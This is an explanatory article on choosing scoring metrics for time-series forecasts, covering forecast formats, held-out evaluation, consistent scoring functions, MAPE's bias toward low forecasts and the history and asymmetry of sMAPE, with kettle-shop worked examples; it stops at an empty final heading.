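# Choosing scoring metrics for time-series forecasts: sMAPE, calibration error and proper scoring rules

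## Time-series forecasts and what it means to score them

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's daily electricity use. Forecasting it means using the values up to some date to predict later values. The forecast origin is the last date whose value the forecaster may use, and the horizon is the length of time the forecast covers. If a shop uses its sales through June to forecast July through October, the origin is June and the horizon is four months.

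The forecaster may be a person with a spreadsheet, a statistical model fitted to that one series, or a time series foundation model, which is a large neural network trained once on many series and then applied to new ones. We can compare all three because each produces numbers that can be checked against what later happened. A scoring metric summarizes that check as a single number. Two metrics can rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders, so anyone who wants to know which forecaster is better has to choose the metric carefully.

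### One forecast, four formats

Suppose a shop sold 475 kettles in June and wants a forecast for July. The simplest kind is a point forecast, a single number for a future value, such as 500 kettles. A buyer can copy that number onto an order form, but can't tell from it whether sales of 600 would be a shock or just a good month.

A probabilistic forecast fills that gap by giving a probability distribution, or a set of quantiles, for the future value. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about July follows a bell curve centred on 500 kettles with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 50. The forecaster can report this same belief to the shop in four formats.

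| Format | Forecast for July |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | 500 |
| 80% prediction interval | 436 to 564 |
| Quantiles at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | 436, 466, 500, 534, 564 |
| Full distribution | bell curve, centre 500, standard deviation 50 |

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For a bell curve, an 80% interval runs 1.28 standard deviations either side of the centre, here 64 kettles each way (Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, section on *Prediction intervals*). A quantile is the value below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability. July sales should come in under 564 with probability 0.9, so a shop that loses far more from running out of kettles than from having a few left over might order 564 rather than 500. An 80% interval leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, so its edges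 are the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Only the full distribution is enough to answer every question of this kind, such as the chance of selling more than 550 (about 16%).

Each row of the table holds less information than the row below it. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes point forecasts, intervals and quantiles as summaries of the distribution. A reader cannot recover the interval from the point forecast of 500. The textbook says that a point forecast can be of almost no value without its interval. That seems a little strong, because a buyer who has kept a record of the forecaster's past errors already has a rough idea of the spread.

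The bell curve keeps the arithmetic easy, but real sales are often skewed by an occasional very large month. The mean and median of the distribution then differ, and either could serve as the point forecast.

Forecasting models differ in which of these formats they produce. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Some models output the parameters of a curve, like the 500 and the 50 above, and some spread probability over a row of bins. Many recent ones output only a fixed set of quantiles, while a few generate whole sample futures, from which the user has to calculate the quantiles. The format limits the choice of score, because a rule that needs the exact probability density at the outcome can't be applied to a model that outputs only nine quantiles. As a result, quantiles have become a fairly standard format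 for comparing forecasts. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compare models on the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 and take the median, the 0.5 quantile, as the point forecast. The COVID-19 Forecast Hubs, which collected predictions of cases and deaths from many research teams, also used quantiles. One reason, according to Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, is that a file of samples has to be very large to describe the tails of a distribution well.

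### Testing on data the forecaster has not seen

Prediction intervals tend to be too narrow. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) attributes this partly to models often forecasting new data less accurately than their fit to old data would suggest. For the same reason, a fair comparison needs held-out data, which the evaluator keeps from the forecaster until the forecasts are in. Hyndman's rule of thumb is to hold back roughly the latest 20% of the series, and never less than the forecast horizon (SAS, *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy*, 2016). A shop that wants forecasts a year ahead would therefore hold back at least 12 months of data.

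The reserved values should normally come from the end of the series. In much of machine learning, evaluators pick test cases at random, but *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) points out that a random split of a time series would let a model learn from days that come after the ones in the test. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, allow random splits in one case, when the series is short and the model predicts only from a fixed number of past values and fits them well.

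With a single origin, each series supplies one forecast for each step ahead, and the results may apply only to the period tested, such as the run-up to Christmas. With a rolling origin, the forecaster forecasts from one date, sees the values up to a later date, and forecasts again from there. The household electricity study forecast the next 30 days for 38 houses from each of 48 weekly origins, which gives 54,720 forecasts per method. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested 25 methods on monthly customer spending at their own company from eight origins, three months apart, with a six-month horizon. At every origin, they retrained the models that learn across customers, using only earlier data, because one training run on the whole panel would have included every test period. The six-month horizons overlap, so neighbouring forecasts share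 outcomes and there are fewer independent tests than forecasts.

Refitting models during a test can change which method scores best. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, compared three methods of forecasting daily particulate pollution, once with models fitted a single time and once with models refitted every month as the origin rolled forward. Both versions scored the same dates. The winning method changed at 35.3% of 425 European stations and 31.5% of 365 American ones, whereas moving the monthly refit by fifteen days changed the winner at only 4.9% of the European stations. Many of the reversals between the two versions are probably swaps between near-equals, because a significance test could not separate the methods at most of the stations. Still, a reader who sees the results of only one version cannot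 tell where the other would give a different winner.

It is harder to guarantee that test data is held out for foundation models, because their training collections and the public test sets come from the same archives. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unknowingly tested three models on datasets the models had been trained on. How much this improves a model's scores is unsettled. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared rain gauges in the training files of the Chronos models with neighbouring gauges that were absent from them. They found no advantage for the gauges in the training files, and estimated that any advantage was plausibly at most 5 to 6% of the models' training loss. Their result covers one model family and one kind of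 data, and they cite earlier work on another model, Moirai, in which the version trained on leaked data scored better on most of the affected datasets. *fev-bench* (2025) names two designs that remove the problem, a test set that the organisers never publish and forecasts that everyone submits before the outcome exists. Researchers can't see where their model fails on a secret test set, and they must wait months for the results of forecasts submitted in advance.

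### An average penalty, read against a naive forecast

Once forecasts and outcomes sit side by side, a scoring function turns each pair into a penalty. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, writes the forecast as $x$, the outcome as $y$ and the penalty as $S(x, y)$, where smaller is better. The score of a forecaster over $n$ cases is the plain average:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i, y_i)$$

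A case is one forecast for one date, so the electricity study averages over tens of thousands of cases and the kettle shop over four. The simplest penalty is the absolute error, which is the size of the miss in either direction. Here are the absolute errors for the shop's four held-out months, alongside those of two baseline forecasts that need no skill.

| Month | Actual sales | Forecaster | Naive (June's value) | Seasonal naive (same month last year) |
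|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 520 | 500 | 475 | 455 |
| August | 470 | 480 | 475 | 440 |
| September | 560 | 530 | 475 | 505 |
| October | 540 | 560 | 475 | 530 |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 | 50 | 40 |

An average miss of 20 kettles would be excellent for a shop that sells 500 a month but very poor for one that sells 15, so it needs to be compared with a baseline. The naive forecast provides one by repeating the last known value or, in its seasonal version, the value from one season ago. The forecaster's average miss is half that of the seasonal naive forecast, and this ratio can be compared across shops of any size.

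The naive forecast is sometimes very hard to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues note that when a series moves by purely random steps from its last value, roughly as exchange rates do, that value is the best possible forecast and any win over it is luck. On a standard exchange-rate dataset, the last value beat every learned model that *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) tried, and the same survey found that papers on its benchmarks almost never report the seasonal naive forecast. Which naive forecast to use depends on the series. On the industrial data of *IND-Eval* (2026), the plain version had 1.217 times the error of the seasonal one.

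Elsewhere the naive forecast is easy to beat. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested Google's TimesFM-3 on 1,000 monthly series and found a scaled error of 0.914, against 1.280 for the seasonal naive. AutoARIMA, a classical method that picks its own settings, scored 0.923, too close to TimesFM-3 to detect a difference. Beating the naive forecast is therefore a minimum requirement, and does not show how a forecaster compares with a decent statistical model.

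The naive forecast can also have a distribution. *IND-Eval* puts intervals around it based on the size of its past errors. With a distribution for the naive forecast, benchmarks such as *It's TIME* (2026) can divide both a point score and a distribution score by those of the seasonal naive forecast. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports the average improvement over the seasonal naive forecast as a "skill score".

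### Three things "better" can mean

A second forecaster for the kettle shop issues the same four point forecasts, but with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 50. Both forecasters score 20 on how close their point forecasts came.

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 80% of outcomes should land inside the 80% intervals. The original forecaster's intervals reach 64 kettles either way and catch all four outcomes, while the confident newcomer's reach 13 and catch only August. If the months were independent, a calibrated forecaster would catch one or none out of four less than 3% of the time, so the newcomer looks overconfident. A calibrated forecaster would catch all four 41% of the time, so the original forecaster's result is weak evidence about its calibration. Measuring calibration takes many more than four cases.

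Calibration is also easy to achieve. Adler and colleagues observe that a model could be calibrated if it ignored its inputs and always forecast the overall distribution of the data. The shop would then get the same wide range every month, which would be correct in the long run but useless for ordering stock. So the third thing a person might want to know is how good the distribution was as a whole, counting both its calibration and its sharpness (how narrow it is).

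Forecasters usually measure the accuracy of point forecasts with sMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which expresses each miss as a percentage of the average size of the forecast and the outcome. For stated probabilities, they usually use a calibration error, which measures, for example, the gap between 0.9 and the share of outcomes that fell below the 0.9 quantile. For whole distributions, they usually use a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is best when they state what they believe. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a common example.

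How far these disagree in practice depends on the data. Islam and Mohammed ranked their 25 methods once by point accuracy and once by the quality of their intervals, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.39. On a public set of Walmart sales, with fewer methods, it was 0.89. Nobody can count on a good sMAPE to vouch for the rest, then, and the choices come in roughly this order:

1. which summary of the distribution, such as the mean or the median, the point forecast should report;
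2. whether sMAPE rewards the kind of forecast the user wants;
3. whether zeros, negative values or large differences of scale in the data rule it out;
4. which other point score to use in its place or beside it;
5. how to measure calibration, if the forecasts carry probabilities;
6. which proper scoring rule to apply to the whole distribution;
7. which ranking to act on when the scores disagree;
8. how to combine scores across series, test the differences and report them.

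## Decide which summary the point forecast should report

If a shop owner asks for "your best forecast" of July sales without defining "best", the forecaster must choose one number from a whole distribution of possible sales. Engelberg, Manski and Williams pointed out in 2009, in a passage Gneiting quotes, that without guidance some forecasters will report the mean, and others the median, the mode (the most likely value) or some quantile. Two forecasters with the same distribution in mind can then issue different numbers, and the evaluator will mistake their different choices of summary for a difference in skill.

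### Three best forecasts from one belief

The shop also sells electric fans, and fan sales depend on the weather. Suppose the forecaster thinks five outcomes for July are equally likely: 200, 400, 500, 600 and 1,300 fans, the last in a heatwave. Their mean is 600 and their median is 500. The table gives the expected penalty of three point forecasts under squared error, absolute error and absolute percentage error. Absolute percentage error is the absolute error divided by the outcome, and its average is the MAPE (mean absolute percentage error).

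| Point forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 180,000 | 280 | 44.5% |
| 500 | 150,000 | 260 | 50.6% |
| 600 | 140,000 | 280 | 64.8% |

Each forecast has the best possible score in one column. The forecaster's beliefs about the weather are the same in all three rows.

The mean minimises the expected squared error for any distribution with a finite variance. If $\mu$ is the mean of the outcome $Y$, then

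$$\mathbb{E}\,(x-Y)^2 = (x-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The variance, 140,000 for the fans, is the same whatever the forecast. The other term, the squared difference between the forecast and the mean of 600, is zero only when the forecast equals the mean. A forecast of 500 adds 100², or 10,000, and a forecast of 400 adds 200², or 40,000.

For the absolute error, imagine raising the forecast $x$ by a small amount. Every outcome below $x$ is now that much further away, and every outcome above it is that much nearer. Raising the forecast therefore pays for as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and stops paying when the two sides balance:

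$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\,|x-Y| = P(Y<x) - P(Y>x) = 0.$$

The median minimizes the average absolute error. Raising the fan forecast from 400 to 500 moves it 100 further from two of the outcomes and 100 nearer to the other three, which reduces the average absolute error by 100/5 = 20. The best forecast depends on how many outcomes fall on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If heatwave sales were 5,000 instead of 1,300, the median would still be 500, but the mean would rise to 1,340.

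Statisticians call a scoring function consistent for a summary if reporting that summary always minimises the expected penalty. In Gneiting's notation, $S$ is consistent for the summary $T$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_F\, S(T(F), Y) \le \mathbb{E}_F\, S(x, Y)$$

for every distribution $F$ the forecaster might hold and every alternative forecast $x$. It is strictly consistent if only $T(F)$ reaches the minimum. A forecaster whom the owner asks for the mean, and scores on squared error, can't expect to gain by reporting anything else. (Proper scoring rules give the same guarantee for a whole distribution.)

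A summary can have many consistent scores. Savage described the family for the mean in 1971, and squared error is its only symmetric member, up to a constant factor. Another member of the family can be useful when a few huge errors would otherwise decide the result. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026), a paper on rainfall forecasts, builds a score for the mean that is less sensitive to large errors than squared error. Other summaries have no consistent score. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the losses in the worst few per cent of cases. If an evaluator asks for that number alone, no scoring function reliably favours the honest answer.

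### How a pessimist beat a statistician

Gneiting's simulation shows how badly a comparison can go when nobody matches the score to the summary. It concerns the daily value of a volatile asset. Each day's value is the square of a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and the spread of that curve grows after a large move:

$$Y_t = Z_t^2, \qquad Z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_t^2).$$

Gneiting sets the curve's variance $\sigma_t^2$ for a given day to a fifth of the asset's value the day before, plus three quarters of the previous day's variance, plus 0.05. This variance is also the mean of the asset's value on that day, and it averages 1 over the long run. Three forecasters each issue 100,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. The statistician knows the process and the current $\sigma_t^2$, and reports $\sigma_t^2$ as the forecast. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts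 0.05 every day. Gneiting scores them on four common measures. The fourth, relative error, divides the miss by the forecast instead of the outcome.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
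| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Excluding the last row, the statistician wins only on squared error. The pessimist, who uses no information, is narrowly ahead on absolute error and far ahead on absolute percentage error, and the optimist wins on relative error.

The absolute-error result comes from the shape of the distribution, not from chance in the simulation. Squaring a bell-curve draw gives a very lopsided distribution, in which the value falls below its mean about 68% of the time and the median is only 0.455 times the mean. The statistician forecasts the mean, so the forecast is too high on most days. When $\sigma_t^2$ is 1, the expected absolute error is 0.97 for the statistician's forecast of 1 and 0.96 for the pessimist's forecast of 0.05, even though that forecast is much too low.

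The results in the other two columns depend on the denominators. Percentage error divides by the actual value, which is sometimes almost zero, so an ordinary miss can become an enormous percentage and the lowest forecast gets the smallest penalty. Relative error divides by the forecast, so a large forecast reduces its own penalty. The optimist's penalty can't exceed 1 unless the value goes above 10, whereas every miss by the pessimist is divided by 0.05.

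Mr. Bayes has the same knowledge as the statistician but learns the scoring function before issuing the forecast. He reports $\sigma_t^2$ for squared error, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$ for absolute error and $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$ for relative error. For absolute percentage error he reports 0.0000000001, because any sizeable forecast risks a far larger percentage error on a day when the asset is nearly worthless. This tiny forecast misses by practically 100% every day, which gives him a score of 1.00. He bases all four forecasts on the same belief and wins or ties every column.

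Gneiting concludes that, before the forecasts come in, an evaluator should either announce the scoring function or name the summary to report and then use a score consistent with it. The two are equivalent in theory, because a score is consistent for a summary exactly when that summary is the optimal forecast under the score. Naming the summary is probably safer in practice, since a forecaster can follow "report the mean" without working out which forecast is optimal under a scoring function.

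The simulation is an extreme case, since nobody would sell a forecast that never changes. If the distribution were symmetric, its mean and median would coincide and the statistician would have the lowest absolute error too. But the same problem also occurs elsewhere. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) reports a synthetic experiment on predicting how long it takes for something to happen. Mismatched pairs of summary and score ranked the forecasters incorrectly, and scoring their medians with absolute error restored the correct ranking.

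### Why MAPE favours low forecasts

The forecast of 400 fans won on MAPE although it lies below both the mean and the median. A percentage error is an absolute error with a weight of $1/y$, so a miss counts for more when sales turn out low. If $f$ is the forecaster's density, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{|x-Y|}{Y} = \int |x-y|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy = c\int |x-y|\,g(y)\,dy, \qquad g(y) = \frac{f(y)}{c\,y},$$

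where the constant $c$ makes $g$ a proper density. The last integral is an expected absolute error under $g$, so the median argument applies again and the best forecast is the median of $g$. Gneiting calls it the (−1)-median. Dividing each of the five fan probabilities by its outcome and rescaling gives 42%, 21%, 17%, 14% and 6%. The running total passes one half at 400.

Shifting weight towards small outcomes can lower the median but never raise it. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), a paper on sales forecasting, notes that the result is sometimes much lower than the ordinary median. The size of the drop depends on how wide the distribution is relative to its level. For the kettles, with a bell curve centred on 500 and a standard deviation of 50, the MAPE target is about 495, and a buyer would not notice the difference. *Do we want coherent hierarchical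 forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives a skewed example with density $y\,e^{-y}$, which has a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. Dividing the density by $y$ leaves $e^{-y}$, whose median is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, about a third of the original mean.

In three surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents evaluated forecasts with the absolute percentage error, and at most 10% used the squared error. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter by Stephan Kolassa, Bahman Rostami-Tabar and Enno Siemsen, describes how a forecaster who understands the absolute percentage error could be tempted to cut every number from the software by, say, 10% to get a better score. The symmetric version, sMAPE, has its own optimal forecast, which also differs from the mean.

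### Working back from the decision

It therefore makes sense to start with how the forecast will be used. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) recommends establishing what the forecast will be used to decide, working out which summary that decision needs, choosing a score consistent with that summary, and only then starting to model.

For a stock level, the summary is usually a quantile. Suppose the shop loses $9 of profit on each kettle it could have sold but didn't have, and pays $1 for each kettle left over. Ordering one more kettle is worthwhile as long as its chance of selling is above 10%. The shop should therefore order up to the 0.9 quantile, which for July is 564 kettles. In general, the right quantile level is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of being one unit over. The pinball loss for the 0.9 quantile, which weights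 shortfalls nine times as heavily as surpluses, is consistent for that quantile.

A budget total should be built from means, because means add up and the other summaries generally don't. If the shop expected the fan distribution above in each of three summer months, its expected sales would be 1,800. Three medians add up to 1,500, and three MAPE-optimal forecasts to 1,200, a third too low. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* makes the same point about retailers, whose store forecasts have to sum to a regional forecast. For two independent products with the density $y\,e^{-y}$, the MAPE-optimal forecast of the total is 2.674, but the MAPE-optimal forecasts for each product add up to only 1.386. With squared error, both the forecast of the total and the sum of the product forecasts are 4, whether or not the products' sales are independent. The paper calls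 it nonsensical to use MAPE to judge forecasts that must add up.

The right staffing level depends on the consequences of a shortage. A warehouse manager who schedules ordinary hours in advance and covers any shortfall with overtime loses a full wage on each idle hour but only the overtime premium on each missing one. If overtime pays double, the two costs are equal and the manager should schedule the median of forecast demand. At time and a half, the premium is half a wage, so the manager should schedule the 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one-third, quantile. A hospital ward would want a much higher quantile because missing staff can endanger patients.

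The median works worst for slow-moving products. *Error measures* gives the example of a product that sells 0.6 units a day on average, with randomly timed sales (a Poisson distribution). It sells nothing on 55% of days, so the median is zero. A ranking by absolute error therefore favours a forecaster who always predicts zero, even though the shop would sell about 219 units a year. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors for such series. According to *On Forecast Stability* (2023), the organisers of M5, a competition on retail sales, used a squared-error score because the series had so many zeros.

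Some decisions need more than a summary of each series. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) forecast the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks and got nearly flat lines. A nearly flat line is close to the best forecast under squared error, because hardly any of the variation in returns is predictable. But an investor choosing among stocks needs to know which will outperform the others, and the flat forecasts ranked them poorly. When the researchers trained models directly on the correlation across stocks, the ranking improved, but the forecasts swung more than 20 times as widely as the returns, which would make them useless for judging how much money was at stake.

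A foundation model's training loss determines what it learns to report. Wan and colleagues list the training losses of eighteen such models. Six, including the original TimesFM, were trained on squared error, so they aim to forecast the mean. Six, including Chronos-2, were trained on quantiles and report the median. The other six, including Moirai and the first Chronos, fit a whole distribution, from which the user can take any summary. A leaderboard that ranks all eighteen by absolute error puts the mean-trained models at a disadvantage on skewed data, however well they have learned the series.

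### One number and several scores

Forecasting competitions often collect one number per future value and score it in several ways. In the M4 competition, entrants forecast 100,000 series, and the organisers ranked them on an average of sMAPE and MASE, both relative to a naive forecast. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the absolute error by a constant for each series, so the median minimises its expected value. The forecast that minimises expected sMAPE has no name and, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020), has to be found numerically. In *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the competition, Kolassa (2020) argued that a single number can't be best on several measures at once, so there was little sense in scoring it on all of them. *Forecasting* says that this "usually makes no sense", and the survey *Operational Research*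 (2023) agrees. Kolassa wanted entrants to submit full distributions, from which an evaluator can take the right summary for each score.

Before the competition began, Spyros Makridakis, who ran it, objected on practical grounds that asking for full distributions would have excluded more than 95% of the methods (Hyndman published the exchange in *M4 Forecasting Competition*). Rob Hyndman answered that exponential smoothing, one of the families Makridakis had named, can produce prediction intervals. After the competition the organisers' position came somewhat closer to Kolassa's. They suggested that future competitions could ask for prediction intervals at several levels, according to *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings* (Egrioglu and Fildes, 2020).

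Robert Fildes and Makridakis gave a broader defence in *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988). They argued that any one forecast has too many uses for anybody to match the training loss to the evaluation score, and that there was little evidence that matching would change which methods did better. A sales forecast goes to the buyer, the accountant and the warehouse, and the firm may want all three to work from the same figure. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* supports the second claim with a large empirical study in which the choice of measure made only small differences. However, *The M4 competition* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020) reports that the team that won M4's weekly series did so partly by tuning to an indicator that matched the competition's error measure. That is one case, and the team also reviewed and corrected doubtful forecasts by hand, so nobody can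 say how much the matching contributed.

Fildes and Makridakis are probably right about averages over many series with fairly symmetric errors, like the kettles. Their argument is weak for fans, spare parts or anything else with a long upper tail, where the mean can be several times the MAPE target. A firm that needs to publish a single number should still label it. It can publish the mean, say that it is the mean, and use squared error to choose between forecasters. *Error measures*, which Kolassa co-wrote, suggests looking at several scores. Others can appear beside squared error, provided the reader remembers that each rewards a different forecast.

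If the forecaster supplies a full distribution, the evaluator can take a different point forecast from it for each metric. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) did this when comparing models of daily sales, taking each model's median for absolute error and its (−1)-median for MAPE. A set of nine quantiles is enough for some metrics but not others, because it includes the median, but the mean of a skewed series depends heavily on the distribution above the 0.9 quantile, which the forecaster has not specified.

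## Compute sMAPE and see what it rewards

For forecasts $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ over $n$ cases, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2\,|y_i-x_i|}{|y_i|+|x_i|}.$$

For July, the kettle forecaster predicted 500 and the shop sold 520. The error is 20 and the average of the two numbers is 510, which gives 20/510, or 3.9%. The table shows the same calculation for the other months and the two baselines.

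| Month | Forecaster | Naive | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 3.9% | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| August | 2.1% | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| September | 5.5% | 16.4% | 10.3% |
| October | 3.6% | 12.8% | 1.9% |
| sMAPE | 3.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |

The three forecasts rank in the same order on sMAPE as on mean absolute error. The forecaster's MAPE is also 3.8%, because putting the forecast or the outcome in the denominator makes little difference when misses are a few per cent, though it does matter when they are large.

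A single term can't exceed 200%. Some authors leave out the 2, which gives a scale from 0% to 100%, where the kettle forecaster would score 1.9%. Both versions are called sMAPE, so anyone comparing scores from two papers should check the formulas first. One model may look twice as good as another only because its paper used the 100% scale.

### Forty years of slightly different formulas

In a 1985 book on long-range forecasting, J. Scott Armstrong pointed out that MAPE favours estimates below the actual values. To correct this, he proposed an "adjusted MAPE", which divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Rob Hyndman traced the formula's later history in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, and found mistakes at almost every step.

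Armstrong gave the range as 0 to 200 but put no absolute values in the denominator, so his score turns negative when the forecast and the outcome sum to less than zero, and infinite when they sum to zero. In 1986 Flores halved the measure and gave its upper limit as 100, which is wrong for the same reason. In 1993 Spyros Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE", without crediting Armstrong, and took the absolute value of the sum, $|y+x|$. That keeps the score positive but leaves it without an upper limit. Makridakis and Michèle Hibon's 2000 report on the M3 forecasting competition went back to Armstrong's denominator and gave the range as −200 to 200. The version at the top of this section, which uses $|y|+|x|$, comes from an unpublished 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang.

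When every forecast and outcome is positive, all of these definitions agree except for Flores's factor of two. The M3 data were positive but some of the forecasts were not, so the choice of definition affected the scores. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any of the definitions. He also notes that a 2006 paper he wrote with Anne Koehler had the direction of MAPE's bias backwards. The software library permetrics offers four variants to avoid ambiguity. Its documentation page, *SMAPE*, still credits Armstrong with a definition that uses absolute values, although he left them out.

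By the M4 competition in 2018, the organisers knew about the criticisms of sMAPE. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* they wrote that it penalises large errors more heavily in one direction than in the other, and they added MASE, the scaled absolute error, to complement it. According to Ivan Svetunkov's article *sMAPE* (2026) on his OpenForecast site, they kept sMAPE for its "intuitive, everyday interpretation" and for continuity with earlier competitions. Egrioglu and Fildes cite a correlation of about 0.90 between sMAPE and MASE in M4, but the rankings could still differ, so the organisers averaged the two measures.

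Researchers still use sMAPE. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) follows M4 and combines it with MASE. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026), a study of how data preparation affects model rankings, reports sMAPE beside squared and absolute errors.

### Symmetric in ratios, not in units

Suppose the shop sells 100 kettles. A forecast of 150 scores 2 × 50/250, or 40%. A forecast of 50 scores 2 × 50/150, or 67%. Both miss by 50 kettles, but sMAPE penalizes the low forecast more. Goodwin and Lawton published this objection in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999), and Koehler repeated it two years later in a commentary on M3. The gap is slight for small misses. *Error measures* gives an example where demand is 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%.

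Some published work claims the opposite. According to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, over- and underestimates of the same size contribute equally to sMAPE, which would make it a good choice for inventory management. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* also describes sMAPE as treating positive and negative errors equally. But when demand is 100 kettles, sMAPE is two thirds higher for ordering 50 too few than for ordering 50 too many. That may suit a shop, but its stock manager should know about the difference.

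Now compare forecasts of 200 and 50, which are double and half the outcome. Both score 67%. Forecasts of 1,000 and 10 both score 163.6%. With positive numbers, the penalty depends only on the ratio of the outcome to the forecast, $r = y/x$, because dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $x$ gives

$$\frac{2\,|y-x|}{y+x} = \frac{2\,|r-1|}{r+1},$$

and replacing $r$ with $1/r$ leaves the value unchanged.

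Makridakis seems to have wanted a score that stays the same when the forecast and the outcome trade places. In his 1993 example, an outcome of 150 and a forecast of 100 give a percentage error of 33%, but swapping the two numbers raises it to 50%. The swap inverts the ratio of forecast to outcome, so a score that it leaves unchanged must penalize a forecast of double the outcome as much as a forecast of half, as sMAPE does. Hewamalage and colleagues call sMAPE arguably even less symmetric than MAPE. That is fair if symmetry means equal penalties for missing by the same number of kettles above or below the outcome, which MAPE gives and sMAPE doesn't, but not if it means that the forecast and the outcome can trade places.

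No useful score that depends only on the ratio can be symmetric in both units and ratios. If the outcome is 100, symmetry in units would make a forecast of 150 tie with 50, symmetry in ratios would make 50 tie with 200, and symmetry in units would make 200 tie with 0. A forecast of 150 would then be as bad as a forecast of 0. An evaluator therefore has to pick one symmetry. Hyndman thinks the choice depends entirely on the problem, so he finds the long debate over it of little use.

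### A hyperbolic tangent of the log error

Svetunkov gives a neat way of writing the same thing. Let $u = \ln y - \ln x$ be the difference between the logarithms of the outcome and the forecast. Dividing the top and bottom of the sMAPE term by $\sqrt{xy}$ turns $y$ into $e^{u/2}$ and $x$ into $e^{-u/2}$, so for positive numbers

$$\frac{2\,|y-x|}{y+x} = 2\,\frac{|e^{u/2}-e^{-u/2}|}{e^{u/2}+e^{-u/2}} = 2\tanh\!\left(\frac{|\ln y-\ln x|}{2}\right).$$

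The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1, so for small misses sMAPE almost equals the size of the log error. With an outcome of 100 and a forecast of 110, the log error is 9.53% and the sMAPE term is 9.52%.

The sMAPE curve is nearly flat for large misses. Svetunkov gives the example of an outcome of 1,000, for which forecasts of 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 score 192%, 196% and 198%. If fixing a broken model lowers one forecast from 200,000 to 50,000, that month's score improves by 5.9 points, about as much as correcting a forecast of 1,060 to 1,000 in another month with the same outcome. Svetunkov also cites Stephan Kolassa's comparison of sMAPE to a thermometer that hardly distinguishes a fever of 39 degrees from one of 42.

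A reader can also use the identity to turn a score back into the size of the miss. A term of $s$ (written as a fraction, so 40% is 0.4) means the forecast is off by a factor of $(2+s)/(2-s)$.

| sMAPE of one forecast | Forecast is off by a factor of | Forecasts with this score when 100 kettles sell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 111 or 90 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 150 or 67 |
| 67% | 2 | 200 or 50 |
| 100% | 3 | 300 or 33 |
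| 164% | 10 | 1,000 or 10 |
| 196% | 100 | 10,000 or 1 |

The "everyday interpretation" that M4's organisers valued works in the top row but becomes less reliable further down. Most people told of a 100% error on sales of 100 kettles will picture a forecast of 200 or 0, but an sMAPE of 100% means the forecast was 300 or 33. Averages are even harder to interpret, because an sMAPE of 67% over many series could mean that every forecast was off by a factor of two, or that a third of the forecasts scored the maximum of 200% and the rest were perfect.

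### The forecast that minimises expected sMAPE

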